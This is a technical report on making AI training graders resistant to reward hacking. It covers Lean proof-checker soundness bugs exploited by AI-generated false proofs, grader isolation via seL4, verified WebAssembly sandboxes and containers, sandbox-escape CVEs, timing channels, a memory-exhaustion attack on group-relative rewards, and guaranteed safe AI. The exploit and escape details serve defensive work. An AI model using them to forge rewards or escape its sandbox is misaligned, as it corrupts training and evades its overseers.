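**A missing check (#14807).** Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so a program must not be able to extract data from a proof. Otherwise two equal proofs could contain 0 and 1, which would make 0 equal to 1. The kernel simplified a value's type to test whether the value was a proof before allowing an extraction. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the value as a non-proof and allowed the extraction instead of rejecting the expression. This is the same mistake as in a fail-open grader, where an error counts as a pass. The developers later found a copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel and fixed that too.

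**A counter overflow (#14838)** in Lean's runtime could be used to prove a contradiction, even though the kernel's logic was correct. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when nothing uses it. If the 32-bit counter overflowed, the runtime could free an object that was still in use. An attacker could exploit this on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

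The table also includes two bugs that the Lean Language Reference lists as fixed in version 4.33.0. Comparator, described below, is Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, and lean4lean is a partly verified checker.

| Bug or fix | Cause | Effect on other defences |
|---|---|---|
| #14498 | Missing check: a definition could refer to variables that did not exist | Comparator not affected |
| #14576 | Missing check: an argument escaped type checking | Comparator and lean4lean affected; nanoda has no such bug, but an old version accepted the Collatz proof |
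| #14613 | Missing check: the kernel overlooked some types that might turn out to be statements | Comparator affected |
| #14616 | Name clash: a submission could use names that the kernel reserves for its own types | Comparator not affected |
| #14806 | Caching | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| #14807 | Missing check: a test answered "no" when it should have given an error | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean is thought to be safe |
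| #14838 | Counter overflow in the runtime | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime not affected |

Missing checks are the most common cause here. They are also hard to notice in normal use, because honest proofs still pass.

Lean's normal front end, which turns source code into proof terms, would have caught the Collatz proof. It checks the argument that the kernel missed, so Kumar's proof had to send its data type directly to the kernel. A grader that accepts only ordinary definitions and standard tactics, as recommended earlier, would have prevented this. That is a strong reason to restrict what agents may submit, even when the kernel does the final check.

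The developers have also added checks to guard against bugs that have not been found yet. The kernel now checks that the type of each recursor it generates agrees with its computation rules. It also limits the whole numbers it computes to 128 MB by default, though the user can raise the limit.

### Keeping the submission's code away from the check

Lean's *Comparator* automates much of the audit procedure described earlier. Its developers first built it for AI mathematics competitions. The grader's owner writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, and the submitter provides a "solution" file with the proof. Comparator then works as follows:

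1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the submitted code can change.
2. It exports the results to a plain data format that contains definitions and proof terms but no code to run.
3. It checks that the theorem in the solution is the same as the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported proof through the kernel.

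The export matters because Lean's usual compiled files are unsafe to load. Lean maps them into memory and follows the pointers inside them, so a submitter could corrupt the checking program with a specially made file. Comparator never loads the submitter's compiled files itself. It also can't check proofs that rely on running compiled code, so Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would not have passed.

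Comparator's guarantee depends on six assumptions. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy. The solution must not have been compiled on the same machine beforehand, since that could have altered the challenge. The required programs must be installed, the sandbox must work, and the user running Comparator must not have administrator rights. Finally, the kernel must be correct, though if the owner also turns on nanoda, only one of the two kernels needs to be.

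The last step runs outside the sandbox, in Comparator's own process. The developers argue that this is safe because the worst an exploit could do there is make the kernel accept a bad proof, which it could also do in a separate process. That argument is weaker for bugs like the counter overflow, since memory corruption can sometimes do more than change a verdict. A cautious owner would run all of Comparator in a container and delete the container after each proof.

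Comparator also cannot evaluate an answer that the solution has to supply. For example, someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might write a challenge that leaves a statement blank and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when that statement does. A solution could fill in the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. By this standard, every proof an agent submits during training needs Comparator. But Comparator alone would not have stopped the Collatz bug in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug worked through Comparator too, because the exported data contained the same invalid expression and the official kernel missed it again.

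### Independent checkers

A second checker helps most when it is written independently, because it is less likely to have the same bugs as the first. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, checks the argument that the official kernel failed to check in #14576.

The older version of nanoda accepted the Collatz proof because of an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field out of a data structure, nanoda did not check that the structure was of the right type. The proof combined the two bugs by putting an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a place the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's copy was a week old. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had read the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead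 that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

In #14807, by contrast, a single false proof passed both checkers, with no second bug needed elsewhere. Having different people write the checkers therefore helps, but it doesn't make their failures independent, and the chance that both fail is higher than the product of their individual failure rates.

Lean Kernel Arena is a public test site for these checkers. Joachim Breitner counted five separate checkers there in February 2026. By late November the site listed 36 and tested them on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no agreed answer. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but nine checkers accepted at least one. Many of the tests come from bugs the developers have already fixed, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

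The nine checkers wrongly accepted proofs 29 times in total. Six accepted the invalid proof in one test, which again suggests that their errors are related. Some entries are clearly not independent. The site lists "kefir" and "kefir-wasm" with the same version of the code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. That is why #14576 also affected lean4lean.

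Running a second checker takes little compute. Nanoda checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 16 minutes of processor time, compared with almost 34 for the official kernel. The fastest checker takes about one minute. Most rollouts would need far less time, because their proofs are much shorter than the library.

The disadvantage of requiring both checkers to accept is that either can reject a valid proof. Lean4lean wrongly rejects seven of the 150 valid tests. Checkers also crash or run out of time on some proofs, and the grader must treat these cases as rejections.

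A disagreement does not always mean that one checker has a soundness bug. In one corner case, a data type refers to itself with an argument different from the one in its definition. The official kernel now rejects this case and nanoda accepts it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* notes that nobody has derived a contradiction from the case and that the right answer is not settled. Nobody can prove that a checker implements Lean's rules correctly until someone has written down exactly what those rules are.

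### Verified checkers

Another defence is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean and a formal description of Lean's logic. Its proofs cover parts of the kernel, and work on them exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But the proofs do not yet cover nested data types, where the Collatz bug was. Lean4Lean's code for these types came from the official kernel, so it had the same bug.

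Completing the proof would remove errors of that kind, but it would not have prevented the counter overflow, because the proof is about Lean4lean's source code and Lean4lean, as a Lean program, also depends on Lean's runtime.

Candle, which Kumar helped write, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. It is built with the CakeML compiler described earlier, and its soundness proof extends further, to the machine code. HOL Light's logic is simpler than Lean's, which makes such a proof easier. However, Candle can check a Lean proof only after someone translates it, and the translation needs to be trusted or checked.

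Breitner's lean-inductive-models applies a related idea to Lean. It translates complicated data types into simpler ones and checks the result, so the checker no longer relies on the part of the kernel that generates recursors. It rejected both exploits of the caching bug and gave the right answer on all 247 of the arena's valid and invalid proofs.

### A wager on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof would get past experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it on Lean's forum but need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem's statement. The loser will give the money to a charity the winner chooses.

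A researcher in formal methods and computer security is betting that this will happen. Companies have a strong financial reason to train models on Lean proofs, and such training repeatedly produces models that cheat. The researcher points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the August bugs during a deliberate search or while hacking a reward. Attackers have also long used methods that defenders had not imagined, such as exploiting the physics of memory chips. And people are bad at spotting malicious behaviour in code written to look innocent.

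The other bettor, a programmer who reviews Lean extensions for the organisation behind Mathlib, agrees that models will cheat and that more soundness bugs will appear, but argues that exploits are brittle and that experts have many ways to inspect a proof. For example, if someone writes out the Collatz proof's invalid data type as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the type reaches the kernel. Trying to display the type in Lean's editor also causes an error. Reviewers can examine the exported file safely because it contains no code to run, and the functions needed to bypass Lean's normal checks are distinctive enough to find with a text search. The programmer worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

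The Collatz case gives some support to each side. The proof passed the kind of check Comparator does, and Gopinathan's report came three days after it was published. But reviewers, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating, and its claim was so surprising that people were bound to look. Nobody may look at a false proof of an ordinary exercise, and if the exercise's statement is true, the result gives no hint that the proof is invalid.

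Forty-eight hours is a long time for a grader, because training could reinforce an exploit thousands of times before any expert saw it. The grader could therefore fail even if the programmer won the bet. But some of the programmer's methods would work without an expert. A grader could automatically write each submitted definition back out as source code and have Lean process it again. If that failed, the grader could hold the reward for a stricter check.

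## Isolating the grader

Even a sound proof checker produces a false reward if the agent's code can overwrite its verdict. Programming tasks are riskier because the grader usually has to run the submission to test it. Designers therefore have to isolate the grader from both the agent and its submission.

### What isolation has to guarantee

For a reward, isolation has to ensure that the agent's code cannot:

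- read hidden answers
- write to anything the grader relies on, such as its program, its input files or its memory
- change the score on its way from the grader to the trainer.

"The agent's code" includes the submitted program, even while the grader is running it. The program needs the test inputs, but it should have no way to reach the expected outputs.

Most isolation proofs establish general properties that don't distinguish answers or scores from other data. Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory allotted to it. Access control means that a program makes only the accesses that a stated policy permits. If an engineer leaves the expected outputs in the agent's own directory, the agent can read them without violating either property. The designers still have to show that the policy gives the agent only what the task allows.

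### The seL4 proofs

The proofs about the seL4 kernel come closer to what a reward needs. Besides linking the specification to the code, as described earlier, they show that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity means that an application cannot change data without authorisation. Availability means that it cannot interfere with another application's access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn another application's information without explicit authorisation.

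The kernel's developers presented a theorem of "intransitive noninterference" for its 8,830 lines of C in slides from the Australian research organisation NICTA (2013). Intransitive means that the policy can allow information to flow from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. A reward path needs this kind of policy because the agent should influence the trainer only through the grader. Like any claim about channels, the theorem covers only how information flows, so it would still hold if the grader accepted wrong answers.

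The guarantee depends on the system's configuration. Integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between the domains of the kernel's domain scheduler, not between arbitrary threads, so the agent and the grader would need separate domains. In some configurations, the engineer can describe the permissions in a formal language, and a verified program sets them up when the machine starts.

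Some of the kernel's published assumptions matter more to a grader than others. The unverified start-up code runs before any submission arrives, so an agent has little chance to feed it strange inputs. Devices that access memory directly are a greater concern. A grader that runs submitted GPU code depends on the driver for such a device, and seL4 requires engineers to verify that driver. The proof also assumes that the assembly code manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware correctly. Its argument about how virtual memory affects the kernel's own memory accesses relies on the developers having listed all the necessary conditions by hand.

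The seL4 proofs do not cover the configuration of a typical training cluster. Coding agents need Linux tools, which on seL4 usually means running Linux in a virtual machine. On Intel processors, the virtual machine uses virtualisation extensions, and the proofs do not cover seL4's code for supporting them. The developers have found defects in that code and in the multicore version of seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists multicore verification as work in progress.

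Engineers who want to prove their own grader correct on top of seL4 face another gap. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has proved that the kernel's specification matches the behaviour its reference manual describes. The hardest cases are calls that wait for another process, because the kernel may handle any number of unrelated events before the call returns. The proofs for a few of these cases are almost complete.

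### Verified WebAssembly sandboxes

Another approach is to sandbox only the submission, for example by running it as WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable low-level program format. Compilers translate C, Rust and many other languages into Wasm, and an engine translates the Wasm into machine code, adding checks that keep the program inside a single block of memory. The engine also supplies host calls, the functions through which the program can open files or use the network. A mistake in the checks or the host calls can let the program escape the sandbox.

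UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020) describes VeriWasm, which examines machine code that an ordinary compiler has produced. Its developers checked the verification algorithm in Coq. VeriWasm handles about 10 functions a second, so a submission with 200 functions would take about 20 seconds, which is acceptable for occasional checks but slow for millions of rollouts.

Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, instead verified part of a compiler, vWasm. Their theorem is that if the compiled program starts in a safe state, then

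for every n, its state after n steps is safe.

A state is safe if the program has not yet accessed memory outside its region or done anything else invalid. The theorem holds even if the original program is malicious, whereas CompCert's guarantee covers only source programs without undefined behaviour.

Where possible, vWasm enforces the limit by discarding the high bits of each address. In a region of 65,536 bytes, a write to address 65,540 would change address 4 instead. The write stays inside the sandbox, but the program may continue with corrupted data. The theorem does not protect one part of a sandboxed program from another, so a grader should never put its test code or its record of passes in the same sandbox as the submission.

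The theorem also does not guarantee correct results. Random testing found more than 15 errors in vWasm that made compiled programs calculate wrongly, though none let a program escape the sandbox. Bosamiya and colleagues fixed them, but a similar error could make a grader fail a correct submission.

They also built rWasm, which translates Wasm into the safe part of Rust and leaves the checks to the Rust compiler. It took one person-month to develop, while vWasm took two person-years, and its programs ran only 3–26% slower on average than those of three faster engines. But users have to trust the whole Rust compiler.

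#### Host calls

Sandboxes usually need host calls, which neither VeriWasm nor vWasm verifies. *WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues) describes a bug in the Wasmer engine. When a program made a host call to delete a directory, Wasmer checked the path and converted it to a safe one, but then deleted the directory at the original path. Eight other host calls used the same check correctly.

WaVe is a runtime, the part of an engine that provides host calls. The verifier tracks every effect a call could have, such as writing to memory, opening a path or connecting to an address. It rejects the runtime's code unless all the effects satisfy a central 43-line policy. The program may use only its own memory, files in its assigned directory and network addresses on a fixed list.

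For files, WaVe's runtime first replaces each symbolic link with the path it points to. It then checks the path one step at a time, keeping a count that goes up by 1 for each move into a directory and down by 1 for each move up. The path "../foo" leaves the assigned directory at its first step, when the count reaches −1, even though the count finishes at 0. WaVe therefore requires the count to be at least 0 after every step.

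This proof assumes that no other process changes the files between the check and the access. A process left over from the agent's work could break that assumption by replacing a directory with a link in that interval. The grader should work on a private copy of the submission that no such process can reach.

| System | What the proof covers | Cost | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWasm | Memory accesses in each compiled program it accepts | A median of 6.5 minutes per program from the cloud company Fastly | Its model of the processor, Coq and the runtime |
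| vWasm | Memory accesses in all the code it produces | 0.2% for the sandboxing step, but 3.5–7.5 times slower than other compilers because of limited optimisation | The proof tools, processor model, assembly printer, assembler and host calls |
| WaVe | Memory, file and network access through host calls | On a database test, 1.11 times the time of direct system calls, compared with 1.59 for the engine Wasmtime | 1,357 lines of code, the verifier, the operating system, the program loader and the Wasm compiler |

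VeriWasm checks the compiled program and WaVe checks the calls that program makes, so the two complement each other. WaVe's proof covers one thread per sandbox.

### Escapes from production engines

In 2021, an optimisation bug (CVE-2021-32629) allowed programs to escape from two engines, Wasmtime and Lucet. VeriWasm, a tool built to check Lucet's output, missed the bug. According to Bosamiya and colleagues, VeriWasm's specification was wrong about whether certain numbers were signed (could be negative). The proof about the checking algorithm relied on the same specification, so it could not reveal the error.

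On April 9, 2026, Wasmtime's maintainers released fixes for flaws they had found with the help of language models. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) rates two of the flaws critical, and both allowed programs to escape its sandbox.

One escape was in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler. OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, explains that the compiled code used the wrong address for certain memory accesses on 64-bit ARM processors. According to the advisory in JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, this affected only programs with 64-bit memories, and only if the host had turned off the default protections against Spectre, an attack on processors. The other was in Winch, a compiler that users have to select. OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) attributes it to an incorrect assumption that could let a program reach the host's memory.

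A theorem like vWasm's would rule out both bugs if it covered these compilers and its processor model were correct. The existing theorem covers neither bug, because it applies only to code that vWasm produces for x86-64 processors. It also assumes 32-bit memory addresses. WaVe's proof would not have ruled them out either, because it assumes that the compiled program is already confined. rWasm can produce code for ARM, and Rust's rules forbid out-of-bounds memory accesses, but a bug in the Rust compiler could still allow one.

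Wasmtime's default settings blocked the first escape and did not use the compiler whose bug allowed the second. A grader's owner should therefore record the engine's settings as well as its version. The owner should also expect strong agents to look for bugs like these, since language models have already helped find them.

### Timing channels and memory faults

Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. If two programs share a cache, one program's activity changes how long the other's memory accesses take. If that activity depends on a secret, timing the other program's accesses can reveal something about the secret, even though neither program reads the other's memory.

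In a training cluster, this can matter even if the agent never runs at the same time as its own grader. Trainers often run several attempts at each task, and one attempt may run beside the grader of another, which uses the same hidden tests. Timing can also affect the score directly. If the reward is the submission's speed relative to a reference program, anything that slows the reference raises the reward.

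seL4's confidentiality proof uses a machine model that omits the cache contents that affect timing. Bosamiya and colleagues likewise exclude side channels and speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed.

These proofs also don't cover memory disturbance errors, such as those caused by the row-hammer attacks described earlier. The submission can obey every access rule in the model while the hardware alters the grader's data.

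#### Time protection

Time protection is an extension of seL4 that aims to close timing channels. It uses three methods:

- **Partitioning** gives each program its own share of a cache. The kernel can do this for the larger caches by giving programs memory addresses that map to different parts of the cache.
- **Flushing** clears state that programs cannot share safely, such as the small caches inside each processor core, before another program runs.
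- **Padding** makes the switch between programs take a fixed time. If clearing the caches takes between 10 and 50 microseconds, depending on what the previous program did, the kernel always waits for 50.

Sison explains that common processors lack some of the instructions this requires. The x86 and Arm machines that earlier researchers tested could not flush all the state inside a core, and x86 could not flush the innermost cache without also emptying all the larger ones. Some timing channels on these machines were therefore impossible to close.

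Sison's group worked with ETH Zürich on a RISC-V processor design that supplies the missing features. It has an instruction that clears the state inside the core and waits until a set time, along with a larger cache that the kernel can divide and clear in parts. The proof that seL4 enforces time protection on suitable hardware was still in progress in July 2026. Even a complete proof would assume that the hardware behaves as specified, and it would not address memory disturbance errors.

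### A design with three containers

Few graders can run entirely on verified software, but they can still limit what the agent's code reaches. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, describes a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Every attempt uses three Docker containers, none of which has network access:

1. **The agent container** gives the model a command line, a text editor and a working copy of Lean. Only the source code of the proof leaves this container, so changes to Lean or its library stay behind.
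2. **The compile container** has a clean copy of Lean, which turns the source code into a compiled file. The submission can run code at this stage, but it does so away from the program that decides the result.
3. **The scorer container** compiles a trusted copy of the conjecture and receives the compiled proof. The checker SafeVerify compares the two statements and their definitions, permits only three standard axioms, and sends every submitted declaration through a fresh kernel.

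Adamczewski lists Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between containers as the things that must still be trusted. Docker containers on the same machine share an operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could defeat all three barriers.

The second handoff is also weaker than the first. It transfers a compiled Lean file, which the submission's code could have corrupted, instead of the plain data that Comparator uses. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions.

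Adamczewski rechecked all the submissions from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with Comparator. Comparator did not confirm the accepted solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. The total therefore fell from 147 to 144. Those two rejections show that a grader that fails closed can reject an honest agent's valid proof.

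Open conjectures have no hidden answers to steal, so this design mainly protects the grader from tampering. A coding grader also has to protect its expected outputs. One way to adapt the design is to split the scorer into two containers. The first runs the compiled submission on the test inputs and saves its outputs as plain data. The second, where the submission never runs, holds the expected outputs, compares them with the saved ones and sends the score to the trainer.

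### Replies from the agent's side

Isolation also fails if a protected grader relies on false information from outside. *BesFS* (Shinde, Hobor and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that run in protected memory on a machine with a hostile operating system. In the paper's example, a program tries to open a log of votes, and the operating system falsely reports that the log does not exist, so the program creates an empty one. Encrypting the log's contents would not prevent this. Two existing systems passed the false reply to the program without checking it.

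A grader has the same problem if it relies on the agent's container to report which files exist, whether a process is running or how many tests failed, because the agent may control the answers. BesFS checks each reply against a formal specification and stops the program if the reply violates it. The proof covers a version written in Coq, but not the developers' hand translation of it into 1,449 lines of C.

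### Choosing the barriers

The main choice is where to run the agent, the submission and the final comparison. Running the comparison on a separate machine protects best against attacks through shared hardware, while a container is usually the easiest to set up. In any setup, it helps to pass only data between stages and to fail closed.

| Choice | What it protects against | Threats it leaves |
|---|---|---|
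| Separate machine | Attacks through a shared kernel, cache or memory chip | Harmful submissions, false replies and flaws in the network connection |
| Verified sandbox | Memory accesses outside the sandbox and, with a verified runtime, forbidden file and network access | A wrong policy, timing channels, hardware faults and exhausted resources |
| Container | Ordinary access to the grader's files and processes, if the settings are right | Kernel bugs, wrong settings, timing channels and hardware faults |
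| Data-only handoff | Code, settings and processes that the agent leaves behind | Bugs in the program that reads the data, and wrong answers that it accepts |
| Failing closed | Errors that turn into passes | False passes that cause no error, and lost rewards for honest work |

Grading on a separate machine helps much less if that machine also runs the submission next to the expected outputs. When the hidden tests are valuable, it is safer to run the submission on one machine and compare its outputs on another. If several attempts share the comparison machine, it should accept only data, so that no attempt can run code there.

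Barriers can also be nested. Microsoft's Hyperlight runs Wasmtime inside a small virtual machine, so a program that escapes the Wasm sandbox must still escape the virtual machine. Slashdot's *Microsoft Announces 'Hyperlight Wasm'* quotes the company's start-up time of 1–2 milliseconds, compared with about 125 milliseconds for a traditional virtual machine. At that speed, a grader could start a new Hyperlight virtual machine for every test. Frontier training runs had containment failures in 2026, which is a good reason to use more than one barrier.

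Failing closed, which here means giving a reward of 0 when the grader crashes, can reward an attack if the trainer compares attempts with each other. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed. Each gets a reward of 1, and the trainer subtracts the average reward of the other seven, which leaves 0. If one attempt uses up a shared machine's memory and crashes the other seven graders, those seven attempts get a reward of 0. The remaining attempt is then left with 1 after the subtraction, so training reinforces whatever it did. Bosamiya and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from vWasm's guarantee.

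Each attempt needs its own limits on memory, processor time and disk space, and an attempt that exceeds them should receive a reward of zero. If a shared machine fails, the trainer should discard the whole group of attempts and run it again. Discarding only the attempts that crashed would let an agent avoid a low score by crashing whenever it expected to fail.

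## Extending the claim from the computer to the world

An isolated grader can score a file without any information about the world outside the computer, but some rewards require that information. Suppose an AI system writes the control program for a pump that supplies a town, and the designers want to reward the system for the water the town will receive over the coming months. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes properties that relate a program's inputs to its outputs from those that relate its inputs to outcomes in the world. A proof about outcomes needs a mathematical model of the pump and the town as well as of the program.

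### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

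For the pump, the world model might give the chance of a breakdown at each speed, and the specification might require the town to have water on at least 999 days in 1,000. The verifier would then have to show that the control program achieves this in the model. The guarantee can also be a limit on a probability, for example that the chance of a day without water is at most 1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

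| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
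| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the property must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
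| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, plus a limit on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

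Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A grader that runs a fixed set of hidden tests is at level 2. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### The case for it

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system, especially when someone is trying to make it fail. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper uses bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

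Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model of the world has to be true but need not be exact. This is her answer to the concern that nobody can model the world exactly. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is true whether the real value is 20 or 45. Where nobody can predict what a person will do, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check every one.

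This is the same relation as refinement, with the world in place of the program. The model must allow everything the world can do. If it allows more, it overestimates the danger, so the verifier will reject some safe plans but will not approve a dangerous one.

A second argument is that nobody has to trust the AI system that finds the proof, only the small program that checks it. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about AI-written verified software, Tegmark puts such a checker at 300 lines of Python. The soundness bugs of 2026 weaken this argument but don't defeat it, because a small checker is still much easier to repair than a large AI system. When the verifier can check the system's output, it also doesn't have to reason about billions of neural network weights.

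Bounded tasks also need only bounded models. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error, so the example supports the claim that simple models can be useful, but not that they can provide guarantees.

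Designers can also limit how much time a proof covers. Ammann describes pairing an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier checks only that the advanced controller will stay in states from which the backup could still recover over the next few steps. If that check fails, the backup takes over.

#### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want guarantees that extend to the hardware. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says they aim to make harm impossible under the laws of physics, because even a superintelligent system cannot break those laws.

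In the proposal Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would start with simple devices, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. Examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them.

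### The objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about the future needs detailed and complete data about the present, which designers will not be able to collect for most serious AI risks. Ammann replies that only a model that predicts one exact future needs complete data, and that a model that predicts a range of futures can start from a range of possible present conditions.

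To prove that a tank stays below 50 degrees, for example, an engineer may need to know only that it starts below 30. The remaining disagreement is about how wide the starting range must be. If the measurements cannot rule out a starting temperature of 60, no proof can succeed. For a human body or a city, a range wide enough to be certain of including the true state may also include states that lead to disaster.

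The two sides differ most over biology. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that DNA synthesisers could not meet a requirement to prove their products safe for humans without "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists have not identified about 40% of human RNA, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Dickson adds that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating an entire human body.

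Ammann replies that safety does not require a precise prediction. An engineer could compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect anyone. A rule based on this check would be conservative, so it would also ban some useful gene therapies. The check would take much less computation than simulating a body, but it would still need a reliable way to tell which proteins interact. It would also miss harm by other routes, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin.

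There is less disagreement about people. Ammann accepts that the approach suits neither problems that depend on what particular individuals do nor chatbots, whose language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. A set of possible behaviours can represent a person, but if it includes everything someone might do after talking to a persuasive AI system, there will rarely be anything useful left to prove.

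The most general objection is that a proof about a model does not guarantee what happens in the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified properties of its software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

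Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model. She answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. She also wants a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs, and switches to the backup controller if they don't match. The monitor helps only if the mismatch appears early enough for the backup controller to prevent harm.

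An engineer can prove that code refines a model because the code has a mathematical definition. The world has no such definition, so the claim that a model allows everything the world can do always rests on evidence. The critics doubt that anyone can build a model that meets this standard and still rules out enough to prove anything useful, except in closed and well-understood domains. A demonstration in a difficult physical domain would be the best answer to them.

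### The state of ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to provide one was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to run frontier AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

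The programme has since moved toward software. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the first change to the speed of frontier AI progress. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

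According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end. Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple a technical advisor. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, rolling funding is open for work on cybersecurity.

ARIA says it made the cancellation because AI advanced faster than it had expected, which made cybersecurity more urgent and undermined its assumption that the riskiest models might not become openly available. It does not say that modelling physical systems had failed. But because of the change, the programme will probably produce its strongest evidence about software, where the critics already accept that proofs work.

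### Rewards computed from a world model

Training puts a world model under more pressure than ordinary use does, because the agent searches for whatever scores well in it. Suppose the pump delivers 1 unit of water per step at full speed but has a chance p of breaking permanently after each step. At reduced speed it delivers 0.6 and never breaks. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the return at full speed is

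1 + γ(1 − p) + (γ(1 − p))² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The real value of p is 1%, but the grader's model has 0.5%.

| | Full speed | Reduced speed |
|---|---|---|
| Return in the model | 66.9 | 60 |
| Return in reality | 50.3 | 60 |

An error of half a percentage point reverses the ranking, so an agent trained in this model learns to run the pump at full speed and break it.

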